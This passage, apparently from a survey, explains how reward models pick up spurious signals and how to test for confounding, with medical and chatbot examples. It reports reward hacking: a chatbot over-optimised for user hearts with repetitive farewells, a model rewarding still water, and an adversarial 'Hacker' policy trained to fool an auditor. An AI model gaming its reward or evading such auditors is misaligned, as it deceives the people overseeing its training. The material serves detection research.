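*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents a benchmark of six small grid worlds with a controllable misleading signal. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by standing still in any cell.

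One of the three worlds adds obstacles that sometimes block the agent on its way, so the records include still water away from the goal. The other three tasks use position or colour instead of water. For example, the goal is in its usual place in 90% of training layouts but can be elsewhere in testing.

Their remedy, IMPEC, chooses which runs a person should judge and sorts them into a single ranking. It keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's weights and picks the run whose rank is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. The person's answers determine where that run belongs in the ranking, and so how it compares with every other run there. Ranking 100 runs takes at most 573 answers, provided they are consistent, and gives all 4,950 pairwise comparisons.

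| Task | Standard method | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Water, empty grid | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Water, moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Water, lava to avoid | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, usual goal position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch a key, usual colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door, usual wall | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

These are mean true returns over five training runs, with the spread between runs. The spread matters as much as the mean because the standard method's average combines runs that learned the goal with runs that learned the spurious signal and failed completely. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence for IMPEC "not particularly strong". Five runs per task are few, and the gains on the last two tasks are negligible.

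One wrong answer can also put a run in the wrong place in the ranking, which corrupts many implied comparisons. The experiments kept such errors rare. More fundamentally, IMPEC only chooses among runs that already exist. If the agent stopped only at the goal in those runs, no ranking of them could distinguish still water from success.

People's reasons for a preference contain information that the choice alone doesn't. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) trains reward models on preferences that come with a stated reason. These models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines in test situations that differed from the training ones.

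### When preferences support a causal conclusion

An agent needs to estimate how people's preferences would change if it changed one aspect of its answer. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) frames this as a causal inference problem in which the prompt is the context, the pair of responses is the treatment and the person's choice between them is the outcome.

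Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) set out conditions under which preference data support such a reading. Consistency requires that the recorded choice be the one the person would make whenever they were shown that pair. No hidden confounding requires that, given the recorded information, the pair a person sees be unrelated to what they would prefer. The last condition, overlap, has to hold in practice for the features behind people's preferences, because the same two long texts hardly ever recur word for word. For example, the data must include both tidy but inaccurate answers and messy but accurate ones.

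Paid annotation can satisfy the second condition by design, because developers can assign texts to readers at random. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so the texts they rate are not randomly assigned. If programmers ask mostly about code and also like short answers, the data may overstate how much other users like short answers. Random assignment does not create overlap, however. If annotators only compare tidy, accurate answers with messy, inaccurate ones, developers cannot tell from those choices whether the annotators care about tidiness or accuracy.

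Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also give examples of how naive reward models fail, and show that methods inspired by causal inference can make reward models more robust. They propose an adversarial model that discards information about the user's objective, one of several remedies that work by removing information.

The Bradley–Terry formula can add its own error. It assumes that one score per answer explains all choices, but no set of scores can do this if preferences are circular. Suppose people prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, each 75% of the time. If the old policy produces all three answers equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. If it nearly always produces $B$, the data contain hardly any comparisons of $A$ with $C$. The fit then puts $A$ about 1.1 points above $B$ and $B$ about 1.1 points above $C$, which predicts that 90% of people prefer $A$ to $C$, when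 only 25% do.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of the sampled responses. The same people's preferences can therefore produce different reward functions depending on which policy generated the responses. This can happen without any confounder, and more comparisons of responses from the same policy would not correct it.

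### Feedback logged from use

Annotators are expensive, while millions of users provide clicks, copies and upvotes for free. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues call learning from these signals observational reward modelling, in contrast to using the experimental feedback that annotators give under controlled conditions. User signals raise two difficulties beyond those of paid comparisons: some of them are wrong, and users decide when to give them.

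Errors in user feedback are simple to correct for if their rates are known. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) describes the errors by a false-negative rate $\rho_{01}$ and a false-positive rate $\rho_{10}$, which must add up to less than 1. If a fraction $p$ of users like an answer, the fraction who give positive feedback is $(1-\rho_{01})p + \rho_{10}(1-p)$. For example, if 60% like it, the false-negative rate is 20% and the false-positive rate is 10%, then 52% give positive feedback. Subtracting 0.10 from 0.52 and dividing by 0.70 recovers the 60%.

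Selection, where users give feedback on some kinds of responses more often than others, is harder to handle. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its conversational replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, to paste into a document, but only 5% of the replies they like. The log then shows copies for 30% of factual answers and 3% of replies. A reward model that treats every uncopied response as disliked will score factual answers ten times as high, and an agent trained on it may give facts to a lonely user who wants conversation.

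*Propensity weighting*, which CausalRM uses against selection, gives more weight to feedback that users were unlikely to leave. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the user copied response $i$, and let $q_i$ be the probability that a user who likes it will copy it. A suitable training loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\frac{Y_i}{q_i}\log \hat r_i + \Big(1-\frac{Y_i}{q_i}\Big)\log(1-\hat r_i)\right],$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the predicted probability that the user likes the response. On average $Y_i/q_i$ equals the true rate of liking, so both kinds of answer come out at 60%. Each copied reply counts 20 times, which makes the estimate noisy when copies are few.

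The method needs $q_i$, and the log does not contain it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, estimate it with a second network. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy always means the user liked the response. An uncopied response could be one that the user liked without acting on it, or one that the user disliked. Given current estimates $\hat p$ for liking and $\hat q$ for acting, the probability that the user liked an uncopied response is

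$$\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat q)}{1-\hat p\,\hat q}.$$

With the true values, this probability is 43% for an uncopied factual answer and 59% for an uncopied reply. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as soft labels, updates both networks and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. The log alone is not enough to check them, because the chance of a copy depends only on the product $p\,q$. In a different population, users might like 50% of factual answers and 5% of conversational replies, and copy 60% of whatever they like. The log would again show copy rates of 30% and 3%, but the first population values the two kinds of answer equally, while the second strongly prefers factual ones. Choosing between these explanations requires a reason from outside the log, as it did for the two wards with identical records.

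ImplicitRM did well in experiments. The table shows the share of variance in true preference ($R^2$) that each reward model explained on three public data sets.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all uncopied responses as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Simple propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best rival on each data set | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
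| ImplicitRM with the propensity network frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Simple weighting barely helped on two data sets and made results worse on the third. Wang and colleagues also used some of the reward models to train chatbots, and had another language model judge the chatbots' safety. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the Qwen2.5 model scored 0.84 with the first method in the table and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

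Wang and colleagues simulated the feedback in these experiments. They took data sets with explicit ratings, turned the ratings into likes and dislikes, and hid some of the likes. The chance of hiding a like depended on the true rating, whereas their argument for the method concerns differences between kinds of response, such as facts and conversation. The results are therefore good evidence that ImplicitRM can recover hidden likes, but weaker evidence that it corrects for the selection found in real logs. The comparison with the frozen version does not settle whether it makes that correction, because freezing the network also prevents it from learning the correct average propensity.

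*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on logged user feedback. Users of Meta's assistant can put a heart on a message, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a chat warmly. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been trained to maximise the reward model's score, so the correlation only measures its accuracy before optimisation.

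Han and colleagues then trained two new versions that combined the heart reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to these or to a version without the heart reward. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the heart reward and by 28% with a weight three times as large, but the larger weight lowered the helpfulness score further. The tone became more bubbly, and over-optimising the heart reward produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

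The farewell is a plausible spurious signal. A contented user who is about to leave prompts a farewell from the chatbot and also gives a heart, so farewells predict hearts in the log. The chatbot can produce a farewell at any time. But confounding cannot explain the 28%, because random assignment shows that the new version caused more hearts. It remains uncertain whether hearts measure satisfaction.

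Han and colleagues support that link with a regression in which users whose first-day heart rate was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. The regression adjusts for first-day usage and other factors. But people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, so the result does not show that earning an extra heart makes anyone return. Comparing return rates between the randomly assigned groups would avoid that problem.

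## Testing the records for hidden confounding

Meta's researchers could measure what the heart reward caused because they had assigned users at random. Most teams that train on observational data cannot run such an experiment, and a single data set usually can't show whether a hidden confounder is present. The two wards described earlier had identical records, although confounding was strong on one and absent on the other. Gottesman and colleagues leave it to people who know the disease to judge whether a database contains every confounder.

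A test therefore needs something beyond the records, such as an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, assumptions about how hospitals differ, or a randomised trial. In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) distinguish such tests, which look for evidence of a confounder, from sensitivity analyses like the E-value, which estimate how much bias a hypothetical confounder would cause. Covariate balance, a popular diagnostic, uses only the records, so it cannot test for hidden confounding, although a recent study of sepsis data presents it as such a test.

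### How covariate balance works

Covariates are the recorded characteristics of patients, such as age. In observational data they usually differ between treated and untreated patients, and weighting is meant to remove the difference. The analyst uses the covariates to estimate each patient's probability of receiving the treatment, known as the propensity score. Each patient gets a weight of one divided by the probability of the action they received, so patients who received an unlikely action count for more. The analyst then compares the weighted average of every covariate between the groups. Analysts commonly accept differences below 0.25 standard deviations, or below 0.1 under a stricter rule.

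Suppose the first ward's database records whether each patient is old, and 70% of severe patients and 30% of mild patients are old. Old patients then make up 66% of the treated group and 34% of the untreated group. Weighting on age balances the groups exactly, at 50% old each, but 87% of the weighted treated group is severely ill, compared with 13% of the weighted untreated group. If age affects survival only through severity, estimated survival is 0.55 with treatment and 0.84 without, so the learner still withholds treatment from everyone.

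The same thing happens with any numbers. For any function $g$ of the recorded state $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[A=a]\,g(S)}{P(a \mid S)}\right] = \mathbb{E}[g(S)].$$

Among patients with the same recorded state $S$, a fraction $P(a \mid S)$ received action $a$. Weighting each of them by $1/P(a \mid S)$ makes them count as much as the whole group. This calculation does not use the hidden variable, so correct weights balance the recorded variables whether or not a confounder is missing.

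### Balance in the sepsis records

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the check to the sepsis problem that the AI Clinician made famous. Doctors choose one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels (25 possible actions) every four hours, for up to 18 steps. A patient's weight is one divided by the product of the probabilities of all their treatments so far. At each step, the researchers compared patients who had received different treatment sequences.

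The results did not meet the 0.25 threshold. The researchers also checked whether weighting at least made the groups more alike. The table shows the number of steps in the test data at which it did, for each maximum record length.

| Actions | 18 steps | 13 steps | 8 steps | 5 steps | 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (fluids and vasopressors) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 (fluids only) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

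Reducing the number of actions helped more than shortening the records. Even so, weighting improved balance for at most 20 hours of treatment.

Spear and colleagues suggest that the existing sepsis studies may be biased, by confounding or a poor model of doctors' choices, or that the metric may be too noisy to assess such long sequences. Their results fit the noise explanation better. In the full-length test data, balance stopped improving after two steps with 25 actions and after four steps with five actions. Both give 625 possible treatment sequences, which suggests that the researchers had too few patients per sequence. In the larger training set, weighting with 25 actions helped for three steps instead of two, but this advantage disappeared when they cut the training set to the size of the test set.

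The weights also become enormous. If each treatment had a probability of 0.3, a patient with 18 steps would get a weight of about 2.6 billion. The metric divides each difference between groups by a measure of its noise, and these weights inflate that measure. Balance therefore appeared to improve over time, even though the differences themselves grew. Some calculations produced numbers too large for the computer to store, so the researchers left those comparisons out.

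Clipping and the Hájek method, two standard ways to control such weights, made weighting look harmless at later steps only because it no longer had any effect. Clipping caps the weights, but over long sequences every weight reaches the cap, so the comparison becomes the unweighted one. The Hájek method divides each weight by the average for that treatment sequence, so the weight cancels out when only one patient followed the sequence.

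The 0.25 threshold is also unsuitable for this metric. The usual version divides the difference between groups by the covariate's standard deviation, but Spear and colleagues divided by the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as the sample grows. Two groups of 1,000 patients that differ by a negligible 0.05 standard deviations would score 1.1. Even if the underlying populations were perfectly balanced, random variation would give an average score of about 0.8. The researchers chose this denominator because the groups had very unequal variances, and they acknowledge that the old threshold may not apply.

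A more basic problem affects every step after the first. Spear and colleagues assume that correct weights make patients' later states equal across treatment sequences, but treatment changes those states. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so even in a perfect randomised trial, patients who received them should have different blood pressure four hours later from those who did not. Spear and colleagues overlook this in their proof because they treat the product of the step-by-step probabilities as the probability of the treatments given all the states, including states that the treatments helped to produce. A valid check would compare patients with the same treatment history who receive different treatments next, or compare only characteristics fixed at the start.

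The model of doctors' choices may be wrong as well. The researchers gave rare treatments extra weight when training it, which distorts the predicted probabilities unless they are corrected afterwards. If a random 10% of patients got one dose and the other 90% got another, the model would predict 50% for each without that correction.

The study is therefore poor evidence that sepsis records are confounded, but it does support a more limited criticism of studies that use those records to score a policy by importance weighting. These studies use the same kind of weights, and nobody has shown that those weights make patients comparable beyond the first few steps.

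### Does imbalance reveal a hidden confounder?

With enough data, a perfectly flexible propensity model would balance the recorded variables, and so pass a covariate balance test, no matter how strong the hidden confounding was. Spear and colleagues argue instead that covariate balance is a test for hidden confounding, and would test only for that if the model could fit any pattern. Their argument leaves a confounder out of the propensity model but keeps it among the variables to compare. That variable would stay unbalanced, as severity does on the ward, but nobody can compare groups on a variable the database lacks.

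If recorded differences between the treatment groups remain after weighting, the estimated probabilities are wrong, some patients had almost no chance of one of the treatments, or the sample is too small. Any of these is a good reason to distrust a weighted estimate. Passing this check means only that weighting has removed the recorded differences.

A hidden confounder can cause a failure in one indirect way. If a hidden factor such as frailty lasts the whole stay, a patient's earlier treatments help predict the next one, so weights based only on the current state will be wrong. Doctors who simply consulted the patient's chart would produce an imbalance that looks the same, and weights based on the full recorded history would remove it in either case.

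*Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events*, an international study of vaccine safety, checked for unmeasured confounding separately from balance on recorded characteristics. The balance check required every recorded characteristic to differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations between groups after matching, and 14 analyses passed it.

### Outcomes the treatment cannot affect

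A negative control is an outcome that the suspected confounder affects but the treatment cannot. If treated patients still do better on it, something other than the treatment is responsible.

Lyth, Spreco and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines*, followed 245,696 Swedes aged 65 or over through one winter. After adjustment for age, sex, illnesses and country of birth, vaccinated people had a 75% lower rate of hospital admission for COVID-19. The researchers then compared deaths from all causes, which the vaccine should barely change over six months. Vaccinated people died at only 0.43 times the rate of unvaccinated people (interval 0.40 to 0.45).

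Preventing COVID-19 can hardly explain such a gap, because only 519 people went to hospital with the disease, while 4,822 people died. When the researchers excluded those 519, the ratio was still 0.45. The gap was also larger in the first 90 days (a ratio of 0.34) than afterwards (0.60), as one would expect if people close to death had not been vaccinated.

The pattern across groups also points to frailty. Among people vaccinated the previous year, those who skipped the new vaccine died at three times the rate of those who got it. Many who skipped it had probably become too ill to get it. Among people who had received only earlier doses, the adjusted ratio was 0.90 and not statistically significant.

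The control shows a bias but not how much of the 75% it explains. If frailty distorted both outcomes by the same factor, the true reduction in hospital admissions would be $1 - 0.25/0.43$, or about 42%. But frailty may affect deaths much more than admissions for COVID-19. Lyth and colleagues simulated a population with less of this bias and estimated 69%. The estimate returned to 74% once they adjusted for other illnesses. Their simulation removed everyone who died during the study, so it used information from after vaccination and cannot establish how much of the 75% is due to bias.

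Studies of influenza vaccines have the same problem. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, found that nearly half of the studies still showed significant apparent vaccine effects outside the influenza season after adjustment. Observational studies had estimated that the vaccine halved deaths among elderly people, although influenza accounted for less than a tenth of their deaths.

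Neither failing nor passing a negative control test is conclusive. *Negative controls*, a methodological article, notes that measurement error or selection can also produce a false association and make the test fail, and that the test can pass despite confounding when two opposing biases cancel.

A small control analysis may also miss a bias large enough to matter. *CYP2D6 Metabolizer Phenotype and New Persistent Opioid Use After Spine Surgery* examined whether a gene variant leads patients to keep taking opioids, and used persistent use of stomach-acid drugs as a control. Only 60 patients had the control outcome. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of about 3.6, but the odds ratio for the main effect was only about 1.5. The control's odds ratio was 1.88, larger than the main effect's but not statistically significant.

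The control outcome must also depend on the suspected confounder. The vasopressin study discussed earlier checked whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks. There is no obvious reason why frailty would affect which block a death falls in, so the check would probably find nothing even if confounding were strong. A better control for a sepsis policy would be an outcome that sicker patients have more often but that fluids and vasopressors cannot change.

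### Comparing hospitals

Comparing records from several hospitals can reveal a confounder that records from one hospital cannot. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients as the first ward and uses the same drug, but treats 50% of mild patients instead of 10%. It treats 70% of its patients overall, compared with 50% on the first ward. Survival among treated patients is 0.65 at the second hospital and 0.542 on the first ward, because the second hospital's treated group contains a larger share of mild cases. If both places had chosen patients by lottery, survival among the treated would be 0.71 in each, however many they treated. A correlation across hospitals between the treatment rate and survival among treated patients is therefore a possible sign of hidden confounding.

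Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, turn this idea into a test. They take two patients from each hospital and check whether the first patient's treatment helps predict the second's outcome, given the second's treatment and both patients' covariates. They repeat this with new pairs and combine the results. Their 2025 version fits two models in each hospital, one for who gets treated and one for outcomes, and checks whether the two models' coefficients vary together across hospitals.

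Both tests assume that, without a hidden confounder, hospitals' treatment habits are unrelated to their patients' outcomes. That may be false. If specialist hospitals treat more aggressively and also have better nurses, the tests will raise a false alarm. The tests also cannot detect confounding unless hospitals differ in their treatment habits or in how common the hidden factor is.

A simpler test only checks whether similar patients given the same treatment do equally well at every hospital. It cannot distinguish hidden confounding from any other difference between hospitals. The table shows how the tests performed on simulated data from 100 hospitals with 100 patients each, where baseline outcomes varied between hospitals. Each test had a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

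| Test | False alarms, linear data | Detection, linear data | False alarms, curved data | Detection, curved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 test, flexible enough model | 6% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| 2025 test, linear model | 5% | 100% | 65% | 53% |
| 2022 test, flexible version | 2% | 70% | 11% | 35% |
| Simple agreement, flexible version | 43% | 42% | 38% | 34% |

The 2025 test works very well with the right model. With the wrong model, it reported a hidden confounder more often when there was none than when there was one. A hospital would not know whether its model was right, because the true relationship between illness, treatment and survival is what the analyst is trying to learn.

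Karlsson and Krijthe also tested the method on real records of American twins, with states in place of hospitals, but they generated the treatments and outcomes themselves. The method has still not been demonstrated on a real treatment decision. The number of sites matters more than the number of patients at each, so the stroke registry's 20 hospitals may be too few. The 227 hospitals used to test the vasopressin rule would be more promising.

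### Comparing the records with a trial

A randomised trial gives the most direct test. In *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, Liu and Xie (2025) estimate the treatment's effect from the trial and again from the records. They then resample both data sets many times, recalculating the difference between the two estimates each time. If the middle 95% of these differences does not include zero, they conclude that the records are confounded.

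Such a trial can be small. In a large database from the first ward, treatment appears to lower survival by 0.308, but it actually raises survival by 0.06. A trial of about 50 patients would have an 80% chance of revealing the discrepancy, while showing that the treatment works would take about 1,900. The trial must be much larger when confounding is just strong enough to reverse the decision. If clinicians treated 57% of severe patients and 43% of mild ones, exposing the bias would take about 1,600 patients. A trial that finds no significant difference from the records may therefore miss a bias that makes the learner choose the worse treatment.

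Liu and Xie report that, in a linear model, the test's power depends on the confounder's variance and not on the size of its effect. This can be only approximately true, and only for strong confounders. In their model the bias is $\beta_U\delta_A$, where $\beta_U$ is the confounder's effect on the outcome and $\delta_A$ is how much the confounder differs between treated and untreated patients. A larger $\beta_U$ increases both the bias and the noise, and when the confounder is strong the two grow roughly in proportion. But as $\beta_U$ approaches zero, the bias that the test is meant to detect disappears.

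With enough data, a yes-or-no test for confounding will reject almost any observational study, because some confounding is nearly always present. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the confounding's minimum strength. It measures strength by $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the hidden variable can multiply or divide the odds of treatment. $\Gamma$ is 1 without confounding and 9 on the first ward. For each $\Gamma$, the paper calculates the range of treatment effects compatible with the records. The smallest $\Gamma$ whose range agrees with the trial, allowing for sampling error, is a lower bound on the strength of the real confounding.

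De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested their method on hormone replacement therapy, using data from the Women's Health Initiative, an American project that included both a trial and an observational study. The observational study suggested that the therapy protected women from heart disease and stroke, while the trial indicated the opposite. Researchers later traced much of the conflict to how long women had already been taking hormones. De Bartolomeis and colleagues left this variable out and checked whether their method would detect the hidden confounding. They rejected the observational result if their lower bound on the confounding strength $\Gamma$ exceeded the value that would be enough to explain the result away.

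| Outcome and women included | $\Gamma$ that explains the result away | Lower bound from the trial | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
| Heart disease, no previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke, no previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |

A yes-or-no test rejected all four results, including the heart disease result for new users, where the bound was almost 1. The stroke result for new users fits some experts' view that other confounders remain. All four bounds are small, which shows that a little confounding can overturn a modest effect.

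The true strength of the hidden confounding may be much greater than the lower bound. If the hidden variable strongly affects who gets treated but is only weakly related to the outcome, the bound stays near 1. Biases that cancel between groups of patients also go undetected. The method assumes that patients with the same covariates respond equally to treatment in the trial and the records. If they don't, the difference would look like confounding. The bound applies only to the kinds of patients who entered the trial.

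A trial also tests only the treatments it randomised, which is a limitation when an agent makes many decisions. A trial of early against late vasopressin could test what the records imply about that choice, but it would leave most of the 25 fluid and vasopressor combinations unchecked.

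## Testing a learned reward or policy for reliance on a spurious signal

Records from one source can't reveal a hidden confounder by themselves, and nobody can go back and treat a past patient differently. A reward model trained on those records is easier to examine because anyone with access to it can change an input and see how the score changes. These tests show which features the model relies on, but deciding whether that reliance is a mistake takes knowledge from outside the records.

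### Changing one feature

The basic test changes the suspect feature, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the predicted reward moves. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x, y(1)) - \hat r(x, y(0))\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature.

The test should edit the feature directly, because existing answers that have the feature may also differ in other ways from those that lack it. Comparing the average scores of the two groups repeats the confusion between seeing an action and setting it. In the earlier two-feature example, tidier answers also tended to be more accurate, so a reward model that ignores tidiness would still give answers 0.60 points more on average for each extra unit of tidiness. Changing only the tidiness would leave its score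 unchanged. For the model that puts a weight of 0.652 on tidiness, the comparison gives 0.90, while the direct test gives the correct 0.652.

The test is simple when the inputs are numbers. Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned reward for their reaching robot responded to a tiny change in each input. The reward rose with the speed of one joint, which explains the spinning. It also rose with the difference between the arm's and the target's positions along one axis, although it should have fallen.

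Text is harder to edit cleanly. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, ask a language model to switch one feature of a text and change nothing else, but the rewriter tends to fix typos too. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points. When the rewriter switched the opening back to a vowel, the new version also scored −5.6, because it had no typos either. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

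The double rewrite is unbiased if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. It costs about $60 for 25,000 reviews. On several leading reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects of length and complexity than the double rewrite did. One developer had built a model to correct several biases in an earlier one, including a preference for length. Measured with the double rewrite, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

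Some features cannot be changed without changing others. Lengthening an answer also adds content, so the measured effect of length depends partly on what the rewriter chose to add. There is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite.

The method also needs someone to name the suspect feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose such features. The model reads two answers and suggests behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. After the model was trained on the results of such edits, fewer than half of its proposals (38% to 48%) moved the reward as predicted in both directions.

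Requiring both the addition and the removal to work is a sensible precaution, because He and colleagues compare single rewrites with originals. A rewriter that always tidies the text raises the score whether it is adding or removing, which makes additions more likely to pass and removals more likely to fail. Additions did succeed more often than removals in eight of the nine combinations of trained explainer and reward model.

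These tests don't show whether a feature should matter. Switching a patient's record from untreated to treated lowers the survival predicted by the first ward's reward model by 0.308. It lowers the prediction by exactly the same amount in a model trained on the second ward, where treatment really does that much harm. People can often tell that typos or tidiness should not affect a score for accuracy, but they can't tell by intuition whether a drug works.

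### Test sets that break the correlation

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from training. These come from the same source, so a spurious signal predicts them as well as it predicted the training data. Tien and colleagues found that a reward model could score 93–98% on such comparisons and still produce a useless policy. The two-feature example shows that this check can even favour the worse model. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model ranks the more accurate answer higher, assuming normally distributed features and two independently drawn answers per pair.

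| Tidiness and accuracy in the test pairs | Model that uses tidiness | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated at 0.9, as in training | 88% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 62% | 80% |
| Correlated at −0.9 | 27% | 80% |

A developer who saw only the first row would choose the model that uses tidiness.

*RM-Bench* (2024), a public test of this kind for chatbot reward models, presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with Markdown formatting (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, and the incorrect answer has it in the hard pairs. One of the best reward models of 2024 ranked 70.1% of all pairs correctly but only 46.6% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

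A test set can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled text for surface features that predict the label. In the safety part of RewardBench2, another test for reward models, apologetic refusals predicted the label with an odds ratio of 161. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising an apology, though *UNMASK* did not test whether any particular model does this.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for shortcuts inside a trained classifier without specifying in advance what they might be. They take inputs from different classes that the classifier puts in the same class, and find the internal features that these inputs share. For example, if the classifier labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the two images may share a watery background. This method works only if the data include correctly labeled examples where the shortcut fails.

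Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so testers can check those reasons too. *R-Align* (2026) compares them with a reference explanation. Models often chose correctly for the wrong reasons, even with GPT-5 as the judge, though more capable models did so less often. The models differed little in ordinary accuracy.

A reversed test set covers only the correlation that its designers thought of. It may also lack the cases that matter most, because a new policy can create them. In the water-glass tasks of Chen and colleagues, the training and test environments are identical, and the link between still water and success breaks only when an agent stops somewhere else. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues more generally that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from those of the policy being trained.

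Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to another feature, even with access to the true reward of every answer in the set. Two corrected reward models can agree on all of those answers and still differ on answers that only an optimised policy would produce.

In a demonstration by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made a small chatbot's answers shorter, but the chatbot also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend sampling from the optimised policy and tracking several features at once, such as length, confidence and flattery. They reviewed 30 published corrections and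 found that none came with enough evidence to show that a bias had gone.

To follow part of this advice without treating anyone, a hospital could calculate what a new policy would recommend for past patients and have clinicians read the recommendations. It would not learn how those patients would have fared under the new policy.

### Recovering what a policy optimises

The tests so far need access to the reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning needs only behaviour, and works backwards to a reward that would explain it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply the idea to a language model before and after training from human feedback. If training used the KL penalty described earlier, the best policy $\pi$ satisfies

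$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. An answer that training made much more likely must therefore have a high reward.

The method first trains a network to pick out the trained model's answer from among four answers by the original model. The network's scores serve as the recovered reward. A sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds another network's internal activity from a small number of active features) then splits each score into contributions from separate features. Finally, the method flags the features that contribute unusually much to the scores of 100 to 500 answers already known to be hacks.

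In tests with five known reward models, the recovered reward agreed with the original on 84–88% of pairs. The flagged features included padding and repetition in one case, and stock refusals and hedging in another. Beigi and colleagues then used the flagged features to detect further hacks, with an AUC of 86–91%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary answer, so guessing gives 50%. The original reward had an AUC of 68–72%, and simple rules such as counting words had 58–79%.

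These are good results, but the method relies on known hacks to identify what is wrong. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against hacks nobody has anticipated. The reconstruction alone recovers the proxy reward, including any confounding in it. On the ward, it would show that the software favors withholding treatment, which the hospital could see from the software's recommendations.

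The formula is also less useful for a typical dosing policy, which recommends a single dose each time, so its output shows which dose ranked first but not by how much.

### An auditor and a policy that seeks flaws

Examples of reward hacking are hard to collect in advance, so a related method trains a policy to produce them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks against each other while keeping the reward model fixed. The "Hacker" is a language model rewarded for getting a high predicted reward and for getting past the "Auditor". The Auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's last internal layer, just before the score, as input and estimates whether an answer is genuine.

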